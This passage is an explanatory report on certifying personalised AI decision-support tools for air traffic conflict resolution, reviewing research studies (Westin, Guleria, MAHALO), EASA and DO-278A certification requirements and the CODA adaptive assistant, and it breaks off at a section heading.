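# Certifying personalised AI decision support in air traffic control

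## Controllers, advisory tools and what certification means

Air traffic controllers are licensed to keep aircraft safely apart, each within a block of airspace called a sector. Since the 1980s, engineers have tried to give them software that suggests how to do this. Over the past decade or so, some researchers have built tools that learn how an individual controller likes to work and tailor their suggestions to that person. These personalised tools do not fit easily into aviation certification, which assumes a single product with documented and tested behaviour.

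Most of this research concerns en-route controllers, who handle traffic in the cruise. They monitor traffic, plan ahead, and instruct aircraft to climb, descend or turn. Their most time-critical job is solving conflicts, in which the predicted paths of two or more aircraft bring them closer than the required minimum separation. Aircraft need to meet either the horizontal or the vertical minimum, not both. The usual en-route horizontal minimum is 5 nautical miles (NM), according to *Conflict Detection*, an article in SKYbrary, an online encyclopaedia of aviation safety. *SERA.8005 Operation of air traffic control service*, as published by the UK Civil Aviation Authority, sets the vertical minimum at 1,000 ft up to flight level 410 (about 41,000 ft) and 2,000 ft above that.

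A controller looking for conflicts first identifies aircraft at the same level, then discards the pairs that clearly will not meet and estimates how close the rest will pass. According to SKYbrary, detecting conflicts is arguably the hardest part of the job, while solving them is relatively straightforward. Control centres already have software for both tasks. Medium-term conflict detection automatically compares trajectories and raises a warning, a what-if probe tests an instruction before the controller issues it, and some systems suggest a heading for a pair the controller has selected.

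An advisory is a solution that the tool proposes and the controller may accept, alter or reject. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* describes simulations that Westin, Borst and colleagues ran in Italy and Sweden. The software detected a conflict and drew its advised heading as a line on the radar display, but nothing happened to the aircraft until the controller pressed a button. Controllers could execute the advisory as given, adjust it by a few degrees, turn the same aircraft the other way, or replace the turn with a level change. In the Swedish runs they could also reject it outright and work with the other aircraft. "Acceptance" in this literature is therefore often a matter of degree.

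### One conflict, two good answers

Two airliners at flight level 350 are both flying at 450 knots on tracks that cross at right angles. Aircraft A, eastbound, is 45 NM from the crossing point, and aircraft B, northbound, is 47 NM from it. A will reach the crossing point in six minutes, when B is 2 NM short of it, and the gap will keep shrinking for a few seconds. For equal speeds on perpendicular tracks, the closest distance is the gap at that moment divided by √2, here 1.4 NM. SKYbrary's *Vectoring Geometry* gives controllers the same relation as a rule of thumb, which is that they need 7.2 NM when the first aircraft reaches the crossing to keep 5 NM at the closest point.

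One controller turns B ten degrees left, towards A's current position, so that B passes behind A. The closest distance between them grows to about 7 NM. Five degrees would leave 4.3 NM, which is too little, while a controller who likes a wide margin might choose fifteen degrees and get nearly 10 NM. The ten-degree turn adds about 1.5 NM to B's flight if B rejoins its route at the same angle, and the controller has to monitor the turn and give a second instruction to turn B back.

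Another controller keeps both headings unchanged and climbs B to flight level 360 for a few minutes. At a normal rate of climb, this resolves the conflict within a minute. SKYbrary's *Basic Controller Techniques* (2025) lists the drawbacks: B leaves its most efficient level and must return to it, the climb may create a new conflict with traffic just above, and level 360 is normally used by aircraft flying in the opposite direction. A heavy aircraft may climb at only 200 ft per minute and would then need five minutes to gain the 1,000 ft. In this example, horizontal separation is lost in just under six minutes.

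Both answers are safe and ordinary practice. Which is better depends on the wind, the weight of B, the traffic above and, to some degree, the controller's taste. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) reports that researchers have found controllers who favour level changes, others who favour headings and others who mix them. The survey covers 16 papers and was written by researchers at the German Aerospace Center and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

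People differ even when they have fewer options. Westin, Hilburn and Borst (2015), in *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance*, gave five experienced Swedish controllers and nine trainees a right-angle conflict much like this one, four times each, mirroring the scene so that nobody would recognise it. Level changes were not available, and 50 of the 56 solutions used only a heading change. Seven participants mostly turned their chosen aircraft behind the other, four mostly turned it in front, and three trainees did each equally often. Only three people chose the same aircraft, type of instruction and direction in at least three of their four attempts. A study of fourteen people and one conflict cannot establish how common each habit is, but these results make it hard to write a requirement of the form "in this situation the tool shall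 advise X".

### Why fit the advice to the person

The case for personalising starts from workload. The survey cites an estimate that automation and decision support could cut controllers' workload by more than 40 per cent. It also warns that controllers must read and judge each advisory, and must still solve the conflict if they reject it.

An advisory tool can slow controllers down if they reject too many of its advisories. Suppose a controller takes *r* seconds to judge an advisory and *s* seconds to solve a conflict unaided, and accepts a share *p* of the advisories. The average conflict then takes *r* + (1 − *p*)*s* seconds of thought with the tool and *s* seconds without it, so the tool saves time only if *p* is greater than *r*/*s*. If judging takes 10 seconds and solving takes 30, the controller must accept more than a third of the advisories. For a quicker controller who solves conflicts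 in 15 seconds, the threshold is two thirds. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the benefit of an advisory that draws attention to a conflict the controller had missed, but the threshold is high if controllers find conflicts easy to solve.

Designers therefore aim for strategic conformance, meaning that the advisory closely matches how the controller would have solved the conflict. Simulations give this approach some support, though not in every scenario.

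### Three ways the advice can vary

"Personalised" covers several quite different designs, and an assessor would have a different problem with each.

Advice can vary between controllers. Engineers fit a model to each person's past decisions and then freeze its parameters. Westin and colleagues did this for their simulations. Each of 34 controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Over the next four to six weeks, the researchers prepared a personal model for each controller, group models fitted to pooled decisions, and optimised models that ignored preference. The controllers then returned and received advisories from all three types of model. An assessor of such a system has many models to examine instead of one, but none of them changes while in service.

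With state-dependent adaptation, advice can also vary within a shift because the tool responds to the controller's measured or predicted condition. For example, a tool might show every advisory in quiet traffic but only the urgent ones once its estimate of the controller's workload crosses a threshold. The same controller, facing the same two aircraft, could then get different help at ten in the morning and at two in the afternoon, although no parameter in the software had changed. The rule may be fixed and quite simple to test, but the workload estimate needs scrutiny because it has become an input to a safety-related function. Westin and colleagues took their example of such automation from museum guides that adapt to the visitor, and in 2015 they knew of nothing like it in operational air traffic control.

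Variation over months comes from further training. Either engineers retrain the model from time to time and release a new frozen version, or the model keeps training in operational use, which is called online learning. Further training can be useful because experienced controllers seem to be more consistent than novices, so a model fitted to a trainee may be out of date a year later. The survey also suggests deliberately changing a new tool's behaviour over time, so that it imitates its controller closely at first, to win acceptance, and then gradually moves towards more efficient solutions. An assessor can test each step of this change if the designers fix the timetable in advance, but if the tool sets its own pace from the controller's responses, nobody can list beforehand what that controller will see in the sixth month.

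### What certifying software involves

Certifying software broadly means accepting evidence that a particular program meets its written requirements and contains nothing that makes the service less safe. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains what this involves for control centres in *AMC and GM to Part-ATS* (2019), its guidance for organisations that provide air traffic services.

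The first step is to write requirements that specify what the software does in normal and degraded conditions, how fast and accurately it works, and how it handles abnormal inputs and overload. For an advisory tool, one requirement might be that no advisory, if followed, shall bring an aircraft within 5 NM of another while the two are less than 1,000 ft apart vertically. Each requirement must be traceable to the safety need it serves and to the level of design at which it is demonstrated. The software is then verified by testing, analysis or an equivalent method that the authority agrees to.

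All of that evidence has to come from "a known executable version of the software" and a known range of configuration data. The provider ensures this over the years through configuration control, which means archiving each version, recording every problem and correction, and being able to identify exactly which version is running. Under EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-ATM/ANS.OR* (2019), the national authority may ask for access to these records to check that every piece of evidence can be traced to the version in use. Forty frozen models can meet that test if the provider archives each one, but a model that updates itself overnight becomes a new version that nobody has tested.

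Trained models are hard to certify under this scheme even when frozen. DO-178, the standard for airborne software, requires engineers to trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) points out that this does not work for neural networks, because no particular line of code carries out a particular requirement. A network's behaviour depends on numerical parameters set during training. Retraining changes those parameters, so Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* treats updates as a separate certification problem.

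The amount of evidence needed depends on the assurance level, which reflects how bad the effects of a failure could be. RTCA, an American standards body, publishes DO-278A for ground-based air traffic software as the counterpart to DO-178C for aircraft (Jacklin, 2012, *Certification of Safety-Critical Software Under DO-178C and DO-278A*). According to LDRA, a vendor of testing tools, the levels in DO-278A run from AL1, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to AL6, for software whose failure would have no effect. EASA wants the level to match the worst credible effect of a malfunction, after allowing for defences in the design and in working procedures.

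The obvious procedural defence for an advisory tool is the controller, who can reject its advice. Personalisation complicates this because it is meant to make controllers accept advice more often. The survey warns that a tool built for high acceptance could become too persuasive, a risk that researchers on air traffic tools have barely examined. An assessor who grants a lower assurance level because a controller reviews each advisory would want to know how carefully controllers still review them after a year of advice that feels like their own.

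### Three separate approvals

People speak of "certifying the tool" as if it were one act. In practice approval attaches to three different things.

The first is the equipment. In Europe the manufacturer or the service provider shows that a product meets technical specifications by one of three routes, which EASA's *ATM/ANS Equipment Attestation* describes. The manufacturer usually does not control where the product will be used, so it has to develop the product to the assurance level it expects control centres to need, as EASA's *FAQ n.139175* explains.

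Putting the product into a control room is a separate matter because it changes what European law calls the functional system, meaning the people, procedures and equipment that together deliver the service. The provider must assess that change and notify the authority, which may decide to review it. EASA states that only the air traffic service provider can identify the hazards, because only that provider knows how the sector works.

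Each controller holds a personal licence, earned through regulated training and assessment. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Manual on Air Traffic Controller Competency-Based Training and Assessment* is one of the documents behind that system. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) cites the manual, along with British training objectives, as background for testing AI agents.

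A personalised system involves all three. When a new controller joins the centre and engineers fit a new model, the product might count as the same equipment with new data or as modified software. The centre might also have to notify a change. The new controller's licence shows that the person is competent, but it is not evidence about a statistical model that imitates them.

### Personalisation against standardisation

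*A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* describes a general tension between certification and personalisation. Certification requires a system to follow regulations and standards, while personalisation makes its safety harder to ensure. A system that keeps learning its controller's preferences would need continuous verification and validation to check that it has not learned something undesirable. The survey also calls for some redundancy or control function to ensure that any proposed action is safe to carry out.

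The paper has little more on the subject. Its section on certification and adoption is four short paragraphs long, including one on shared understanding between human and machine and one on training. The section names no standard, assurance level or approval route, and the remark about continuous verification appears elsewhere, among the challenges for developers. This is typical of the field, where experiments have mostly tested whether controllers like the advice.

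The survey cites Westin and colleagues on the tension between personalisation and standardisation, but their concern was with operations. Standard procedures give controllers a shared picture of the traffic, make it easier to hand over a sector at the end of a shift, and let managers set one capacity limit for everybody. If each controller works with a differently tuned assistant, handovers and supervision may become harder, and capacity may depend on who is working the sector.

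Controllers already differ, as the Swedish experiment found, so a tool that copies their habits may add no new variety to the control room, at least if its model is frozen. That is less likely if the tool entrenches habits that colleagues and supervisors would otherwise have corrected over time, and nobody seems to have measured whether it does. Software testing would not settle the matter either way, because a tool could pass every separation test and still leave a relieving controller with a sector full of half-finished turns where they would have used levels.

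## Conflict advisories trained on individual controllers

Personalised advisories grew out of a concern that controllers may ignore good advice if software solves conflicts in ways they find odd. Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn proposed strategic conformance as a remedy, and Westin's doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Strategic Conformance* (2017), explored whether controllers accept automation fitted to the individual. Early experiments did not need a trained model because researchers could show controllers their own past solutions in disguise. Advising on a conflict that the controller has never solved requires a model, and such models have proved harder to build.

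### From recorded decisions to an advisory

To build a model of an individual controller, researchers record how the controller solves many conflicts and encode each traffic situation as numbers or an image. They then train the model on this data to predict what the controller would decide in a new situation.

*Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution Through Machine Learning* (Guleria, 2024), a thesis from Nanyang Technological University, describes how the controllers' decisions were recorded. Eight experienced controllers solved conflicts on a realistic simulated radar display, which logged aircraft positions every five seconds. For each aircraft that a controller had moved, Guleria then compared its path with the one in its original flight plan. The difference showed which aircraft the controller had chosen, when the manoeuvre began, how far the aircraft went off its route and where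 it rejoined.

Guleria's encoding was a list of numbers, such as the angle between the two tracks and the distance to the sector boundary. Van Rooijen and colleagues (2019), whose work Westin and colleagues summarise, used a picture called the Solution Space Diagram, which shows the headings and speeds available to an aircraft and marks in red those that would bring it into conflict. They fed these images to a convolutional neural network, a type of model that finds patterns in images.

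During training, the network receives each image together with the controller's answer and adjusts its parameters until its answers come close to the controller's. The answers have to be comparable, so Westin and colleagues, in a later version of the model, sorted turns of up to 45 degrees either way into sixteen bands. Turning aircraft A right by 15 degrees became "aircraft A, 11–15 degrees". The bands make learning easier but lose detail. In the right-angle crossing described earlier, the difference between 11 and 15 degrees changes the separation by about 2 NM.

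Van Rooijen's team trained one model for each of twelve people and compared them with general models trained on pooled data. The personal models predicted people's decisions significantly better, and they did best for the most consistent people. This suggests that a network can learn individual style, at least in this group. However, none of the twelve had worked as a controller, and novices may be a poor guide. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* mentions an experiment in which students with three hours of training chose heading changes for only 9 per cent of their solutions, and concludes that results from such experiments often have little relevance to professionals.

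### Telling habits from exceptions

People sometimes depart from their own habits, and a model that learns from every decision will learn the exceptions too. According to the survey, Regtuit, Borst and van Kampen (2018) tried to separate habits from exceptions using k-means clustering, which sorts decisions into a chosen number of groups so that each decision lies close to the centre of its group.

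They chose the number of groups that gave the highest average silhouette width. For each decision, let *a* be its average distance from the others in its group, and *b* its average distance from the decisions in the nearest other group. Its silhouette width is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*. A decision with *a* = 2 and *b* = 8 scores 0.75 and clearly belongs in its group, while one with *a* = *b* scores zero and could belong to either group.

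Regtuit's team tested this on a controller told to switch between three predefined strategies, and the method found all three. That is a fairly easy case. The decisions of a controller who is tired, or who has noticed something unusual about the traffic, may not cluster so neatly.

They then used the strategies to write a reward function for reinforcement learning, in which a software agent tries actions in simulation and learns which ones earn high scores. They used each strategy to estimate the path the controller would have produced, and rewarded the agent for staying close to it. Their algorithm, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate of how much future reward each action will bring in each situation.

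Unlike plain imitation, a reward function lets the designer include safety and efficiency, but these can conflict with conformance. Guleria trained an agent this way on one controller's 612 solutions, with penalties for losing separation, leaving the controller's path and straying from the flight plan. The agent kept the aircraft apart in all but one of 612 test conflicts. At one crossing near the sector boundary, however, it turned aircraft the opposite way from the controller it was meant to copy. An assessor looking for the requirement behind that behaviour would find only the reward weights that Guleria chose after repeated trials.

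### A chain of five predictions

Guleria's main approach used simpler models and more data. *A Machine Learning Framework for Predicting ATC Conflict Resolution Strategies* (Guleria, Tran and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with data from two controllers, and the thesis extended it to eight. Controller A, with 23 years' experience, solved 612 conflicts, and controller B, with two years' experience, solved 571. The other six solved 30 to 120 each. All the conflicts took place in one sector of Singapore's airspace, on five pairs of crossing routes.

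For each conflict, the software makes five predictions: which aircraft to move, how far before the loss of separation to begin, what heading to give, how far to let the aircraft deviate sideways, and where it should rejoin its route. Each prediction becomes an input to the next, so an early mistake affects the later predictions. Guleria made each prediction with a random forest, which combines the outputs of several hundred decision trees.

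A's model picked the same aircraft as A in 94.6 per cent of test conflicts and the same rejoining point in 93.9 per cent. Its average error was 4.3 NM for the starting point, 5.5 degrees for the heading and 1.2 NM for the sideways deviation. B's model did about as well. Because the other six controllers had similar styles and much less data, Guleria pooled their 398 solutions into a group model. This model chose the aircraft about as well but matched the controllers' rejoining point only 77.1 per cent of the time, partly because the six preferred different points.

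These are good results for a model of human behaviour, but they provide little evidence about safety. In the earlier right-angle example, a five-degree difference in heading separated a safe turn from an unsafe one. Guleria added a fixed rule to deal with this. Whenever a predicted path brought the two aircraft too close, the software pushed the turn out by another half mile and checked again, until they were safely apart. As described in the thesis, the rule checks the path only against the other aircraft in the conflict, so a third aircraft could still be in the way.

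The test conditions also make the models look better than they are. Guleria split each controller's conflicts at random into training and test sets, and many of them were variants of the same few crossings with altered timing. The results therefore show how well a model handles conflicts similar to those it was trained on, but not how well it would handle an unfamiliar crossing. Several of the inputs listed in the thesis, such as the distance from the conflict point to the start of the manoeuvre, also describe the controller's own solution, which would not yet exist when the tool had to give advice in service. An assessor would want the accuracy measured again using only the information available to the tool at that moment.

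Guleria tested the models on imprecise data by adding random noise to the test cases. Performance held up well with up to 7.5 per cent noise, but at 10 per cent the average heading error for B rose from 4.4 to 5.4 degrees.

Guleria's chain of models predicts only turns, so it cannot advise a level change. The survey reports the same gap in work by Bastas and Vouros, who predicted when controllers react to a conflict and how they solve it. If a controller prefers level changes, a model trained only on turns learns that controller's second choice, and its "personalised" advice may feel no more familiar than advice based on someone else's decisions. Covering level and speed changes as well would need even more data. The survey also reports that existing tools typically offer a static solution, although a conflict keeps developing while the controller considers the advice.

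### Replays and borrowed styles

The first acceptance experiment avoided these modelling problems. In the MUFASA project, Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2014) showed sixteen controllers advisories that were replays of their own earlier solutions, altered to be unrecognisable. According to Westin and colleagues, the controllers accepted these more often than non-matching advisories, agreed with them more and responded faster. A replay matches a person's past behaviour perfectly, which no model will, so the experiment shows the most that conformance might achieve.

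In a follow-up with less clear results, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016) gave controllers advisories in their own style or a colleague's, without telling them which was which. The survey reports that controllers accepted 77.8 per cent of the advisories in their own style and 66.7 per cent of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. A richer display helped the controllers understand the options but did not significantly change how many advisories they accepted.

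If the difference in acceptance is real, matching advisories to the individual saves about three seconds per conflict. In the earlier calculation, judging an advisory took 10 seconds and solving a conflict unaided took 30. The average conflict then takes 20 seconds with advisories in a colleague's style, at 66.7 per cent acceptance, and 16.7 seconds with advisories in the controller's own style, at 77.8 per cent. Most of the saving therefore comes from having an acceptable tool at all. The quicker controller, who needs only 15 seconds unaided, saves no time with a colleague's style and less than two seconds with a matching one. The benefit would be larger if controllers judged familiar advice faster, as in MUFASA. Still, the gain looks modest for something that would multiply the number of models to approve.

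### MAHALO's two simulations

MAHALO, a research project funded by the European Union, studied whether automation should solve conflicts as the controller would, explain itself, or do both. It ran the simulations in Italy and Sweden described in the previous section. The controllers who took part averaged 21 years in the job in Italy and 16 in Sweden.

In the pre-test, each controller solved 36 conflicts, made up of six scenarios repeated six times. The researchers rotated the airspace to disguise the repeats. Every scenario contained two aircraft at the same level heading for exactly the same point, so neither was the obvious one to send behind the other. Each scenario ran for two and a half minutes at twice normal speed, and controllers sent instructions by data link rather than radio.

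The optimised advisories came from a reinforcement learning model designed to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detour. Personal, group and optimised advisories each came with three levels of explanation: a line showing the advised heading, the line plus a Solution Space Diagram, or both plus a short text that included the advisory's target separation. In the main experiment, every controller saw all nine combinations of advisory and explanation in each of two conflicts, with tracks crossing at 68 degrees in one and 134 in the other. Another software agent did routine work, such as handing over flights.

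Westin and colleagues recorded how far each controller accepted an advisory, how long the response took and how much the controller changed the separation. They also asked controllers to rate agreement, similarity to their own solution, understanding and workload.

#### Why the number of participants varies

Sources differ on how many controllers took part. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, by Bonelli, Borst and colleagues, gives 20 for the first simulation and 16 for the second, or 36 in total. The project's announcement, MAHALO's *SIM2B data collection completed* (2022), confirms the 16 in Sweden. The training data also match these counts. The Italian group model used 720 solutions (20 people times 36 conflicts), and the Swedish one used all 1,296 from both countries (36 people times 36 conflicts).

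The main results paper reports 34 participants and 34 personal models, then excludes two people because of erroneous data, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Most likely, 36 people completed the pre-test, 34 went on to the main experiment, and the analysis covers 32. The abstract of Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, gives 35, but the body gives 36, so the 35 may be a slip.

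#### The personal models were not trained

The researchers had meant to train a neural network for each controller, but 36 decisions per person, or about two for each of the sixteen bands, were too few for the networks to learn reliably. They instead looked for consistent patterns in each controller's six attempts at a conflict and built the personal advisories from those. *MAHALO*, a Linköping University project page, describes this as conventional data analysis, unlike the machine learning used for the other two models. Before the second simulation had finished, Bonelli and colleagues described the personal advisories as disguised replays.

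MAHALO is therefore evidence about personalised advice, but not about how controllers respond to an individually trained model.

#### Results that changed with the conflict

| Simulation and crossing angle | Which advisories controllers agreed with | What they did with them |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | Optimised more than personal or group | Mostly accepted optimised as given, mostly nudged the others |
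| Italy, 134° | Depended on the level of explanation | No significant difference |
| Sweden, 68° | Personal and optimised more than group | Mostly accepted personal as given, often nudged optimised, nudged or redirected group |
| Sweden, 134° | Personal and group more than optimised | Mostly accepted personal and group as given, often nudged or redirected optimised |

Personal advisories did well in Sweden and poorly in the first Italian conflict. There, controllers given the least explanation rated the personal advisories as less like their own solutions than the optimised ones. They changed the separation by an average of 1.6 NM after a personal advisory and 0.5 NM after an optimised one. In Sweden's 68-degree conflict, controllers responded faster to personal than to group advisories. But no pairwise comparison in either country showed significantly higher acceptance of personal advisories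 than of group or optimised ones.

Westin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that personalisation makes an advisory system more acceptable. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Union's official record of the project, gives a more cautious account that fits the data better, stating that the effect did not run "in a uniform direction".

Part of the confusion arises because the optimised model differed between the two countries. In Italy, it aimed for separations of 6.6 and 7.7 NM and gave advice early. In Sweden, it aimed for more than 10 NM and gave advice later than most of the personal models. A difference between the Italian and Swedish results may therefore reflect the controllers, the advice or both. The model's solutions were "optimal" only under settings that the researchers had chosen.

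How close a controller's usual separation was to the optimised advisory's target predicted their reactions better than the type of model did. Westin and colleagues split each group in half by this closeness. In the 134-degree conflict with the fullest explanation, the median change in separation in Italy was zero for the closer half and 2.6 NM for the other half. In Sweden, the medians were 1.1 and 3.2 NM. If the researchers compared the halves on all seven measures, at every level of explanation and in every conflict, they ran 84 tests. Chance alone would make about four of these significant, and eleven were, one of them in the opposite direction. The pattern is believable but needs a new experiment to confirm it.

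Explanations had no general effect on acceptance or agreement. But more explanation sometimes made controllers less willing to accept the advice, probably because it made an unwelcome separation target easier to see. A controller who understands advice better may have good reason to change it, so lower acceptance does not mean the explanation failed.

The link with separation is the project's most useful result for an assessor. Westin and colleagues suggest a system that optimises its advice but lets each controller set a few parameters, above all the separation margin. A shared model with one adjustable setting, limited to between 6 and 10 NM for example, would be much easier to test than a separate model for each controller. It might also deliver much of the benefit of personalisation, although MAHALO did not try it.

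### Choosing between the model and a colleague

Guleria showed controllers A and B, who had supplied most of the data, predictions from models trained on each of them individually. For each of 100 conflicts, each controller saw three unlabelled solutions: their own original one, their model's prediction and the other controller's solution. They could choose one, several or none.

A chose the model's prediction, alone or with other options, in 79 conflicts, and chose B's solution alone in only three. B always picked a single option: the prediction in 44 conflicts, the original solution in 24 and A's solution in 32. Guleria adds the first two together and concludes that B favoured their own style in 68 per cent of cases. But two of the three options were in B's style, so picking at random would have produced 67 per cent. The test therefore shows a clear personal preference only in A.

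Both controllers chose the model's version of their style more often than their own original solution. The model may smooth out occasional odd decisions, which could make its advice better than a replay of their own solutions. This is only a possibility, since there were just two controllers, but it is worth testing.

### Trading conformance against efficiency

Guleria also looked for advice somewhere between the familiar and the efficient. The software starts from the conformal manoeuvre *P′*, the one that the chain of models predicts. It generates many variations, discards those that do not resolve the conflict, and scores each remaining manoeuvre *m* by the time *T*(*m*) that the aircraft would spend in the sector:

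*TS*(*m*) = (1 − α) × *T*(*m*) + α × [*T*(*m*) − *T*(*P′*)]

The manoeuvre with the lowest total score *TS* is chosen. The first term of the score measures efficiency, and the second is meant to measure conformance as the difference in time from the conformal manoeuvre. Guleria set α to 0 for the optimal advisory and 0.5 for the balanced one.

The formula as printed cannot do this, because it simplifies to *T*(*m*) − α × *T*(*P′*). The second term is the same for every candidate, so the fastest manoeuvre is chosen whatever the value of α. Suppose the conformal manoeuvre takes 12 minutes and two alternatives take 11.5 and 11. The table gives their scores at α = 0.5 for the printed formula and two possible corrections.

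| Manoeuvre | Time in sector | As printed | With the absolute difference | With the squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 11.0 min | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| In between | 11.5 min | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Conformal | 12.0 min | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Taking the absolute difference produces a three-way tie. Squaring the difference favours the middle option, as a balanced advisory should. Guleria's software did produce separate balanced advisories, so it presumably used a different calculation from the printed one, and an assessor would have to establish which.

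Travel time also measures little of a controller's style. A left turn and a right turn that take equally long get the same score, although a controller who always passes behind the other aircraft would see them as quite different.

Guleria showed the three types of advisory to six controllers in 20 conflicts each. According to the survey, they liked the conformal advisory best, followed closely by the balanced one, and liked the optimal one less. None of the six was A or B, the only people with individual models, so the conformal advisories each controller saw could not have come from a model of that controller alone. The result suggests that controllers like advice that resembles what a controller would do, but it does not show that they need advice fitted to them individually.

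### What MAHALO's designers recommend

Cocchioni and colleagues turned MAHALO's results, controllers' comments and workshop discussions into twenty design guidelines. They advise designers to involve controllers in building the model, to personalise only the aspects in which a person is consistent, and to show advice before the controller has decided what to do. They suggest separation distance as the parameter to personalise. They also want a safety risk assessment before anyone introduces personalised functions.

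Some of the guidelines go beyond the experiment's findings. One says that controllers are more likely to accept a system that adapts to them, and another that advice based on a group's preferences has no added benefit. But in the Swedish 134-degree conflict, controllers agreed with the group advisories significantly more than with the optimised ones. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) presents a revised list that also draws on ARTIMATION, a project on explaining conflict advice, and omits both statements.

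Under both lists, a system should look for the best solution rather than simply mimic its user. It should take the controller's preferences into account where it can and explain any departure from them. According to the first paper, the best solution for a given person may also depend on stress and fatigue, which a model of past decisions does not measure.

### How consistent a controller has to be

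An individual model makes sense only if the controller has a stable style to learn. In MAHALO's pre-test, a few controllers solved the same conflict the same way every time, but most varied which aircraft they moved, the direction of the turn or the separation. The two main controllers in Guleria's study differed in a similar way. Controller A consistently turned the aircraft that would reach the crossing later and sent it behind the other. Controller B moved the later aircraft in 43 per cent of conflicts and the earlier one in the rest.

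Six attempts at a conflict, as in MAHALO, are too few to reliably separate a habit from a coincidence. A controller who chose left or right turns at random would choose the same direction in at least five of the six about 22 per cent of the time. Before approving an individual model, an assessor could ask for repeated conflicts that the engineers had kept out of training, and could set a minimum level of consistency below which the controller gets the group model instead.

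Nobody has established how many decisions are needed to train a model of one controller. Thirty-six were too few for MAHALO's neural networks, while around 600 gave Guleria usable models for turns in a single sector. MAHALO collected its 36 decisions in a three-hour visit. At that pace, 600 would take 50 hours per controller, not counting the further cases needed for testing. Guleria and the survey both suggest training a general model on many controllers and then fine-tuning it for each person. That should reduce the data needed, but every individual model would then inherit any fault in the general one.

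Part of what a model learns as a controller's style may be knowledge of the sector. Controllers A and B knew the airspace and typically turned aircraft by more than 30 degrees, while the six controllers who did not averaged between 11 and 18 degrees. Guleria acknowledges that familiarity may explain some of the difference. If it does, a controller who moves to another sector may need a new model.

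### Whether a model copies poor habits

A model trained to imitate a controller scores well by reproducing the controller's decisions, whether or not they were good. B's solutions took aircraft an average of 16 NM off their routes, compared with 10 to 12 NM for the other seven controllers. B's model reproduced those detours to within 1.6 NM on average, a success by the usual measure. Yet when B saw A's and B's solutions side by side, B chose A's in about a third of the conflicts, typically because they involved smaller turns and detours.

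A separation check would not catch this, because B's solutions were safe. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend measuring personalised systems against ordinary performance targets, however consistent the controller is. An assessor could ask for limits on extra distance, and for an instructor to review the recorded decisions before engineers train the system on them. The review would take more work but could catch habits that no one has thought to measure, such as turning aircraft so late that a small delay would matter.

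A tool's design can also influence how controllers resolve conflicts. MAHALO's advisories always solved a conflict with a single instruction to one aircraft, but CORDIS notes that some controllers prefer to turn both aircraft slightly. The software could not represent that approach, so even the advisories personalised for these controllers steered them towards a different one.

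## CODA, an assistant that responds to the controller's mental state

A tool can also adapt its help to how the controller is coping at that moment. CODA, the Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant, a European research project, tried this between September 2023 and February 2026. It cost about €2.1 million, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership that funded most of it. Its nine partners included the Italian consultancy Deep Blue, several universities and the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA).

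CODA predicts when a controller is likely to struggle and then passes some routine work to software. It does not advise on conflicts. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* mentions other possible responses, such as a request to split the sector. CODA's *Exploratory Research Plan (ERP)* (2024) puts the tools that would do the delegated work outside the project's scope, so the researchers were mainly building the mechanism that triggers the handover.

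### Predicting the tasks, then the person

One model forecasts which tasks the traffic will bring, such as first radio contacts, transponder code changes and handovers to the next sector. A second model, described in *A Cognitive Predictive Model of Air Traffic Controller's Mental States* (Cañas, López de Frutos and colleagues, 2026), uses the complexity of those tasks, the time already spent working and any sources of stress to predict the controller's workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance (sustained attention). The underlying theory separates the mental resources a task demands from those the person has available, so the same traffic can be manageable early in a shift and too much later on.

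Sensors estimate the controller's current state from brain activity (EEG), heart activity, eye movements, skin conductance or voice, depending on the set-up. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) reports that EEG assessed all four states reliably, but gives no error rates.

The "human-machine performance envelope" is an index of how well the controller and the software work together. It combines the physiological measures, questionnaires on topics such as trust and situation awareness, and simulator logs of trajectories, safety and clearances. Bonelli calls it a strong indicator of collaboration. That claim is partly circular, because the index includes measures of trust and acceptance. Controllers also cannot fill in questionnaires while handling traffic, so a live version would have to omit them and would need separate validation.

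### The rule that moves tasks

*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes three modes for CODA. In Manual, the assistant only monitors and informs. In Proactive-Light, it recommends taking over a task and waits for approval. In Proactive-Strong, it starts the takeover itself, notifies the controller and gives the controller a short time to veto it.

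CODA can take over only non-critical tasks. A speed change that smooths the flow of traffic may qualify, but the same change stays with the controller if its purpose is to keep two aircraft apart. CODA cannot take over any task involving flights in a suspected conflict.

Three indices determine the mode: traffic (*T*), task load (*L*) and mental state (*M*), where a high *M* means that the controller needs more support. Each index *X* has a current level *X*c and a predicted level *X*p, scored 1 for low, 2 for medium or 3 for high. The software combines them:

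*S*(*X*) = *w*c × *X*c + *w*p × *X*p

The weights *w*c and *w*p add up to 1. The overall score *S* is the highest of the three results. CODA moves up a mode when *S* has stayed at or above a threshold for a set time, and moves down when *S* has stayed at or below a lower threshold for at least as long. The gap between the thresholds, called hysteresis, and the waiting times should keep CODA from switching rapidly between modes. Proactive-Strong also requires a minimum confidence in the mental-state estimate.

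### One adaptation from measurement to handover

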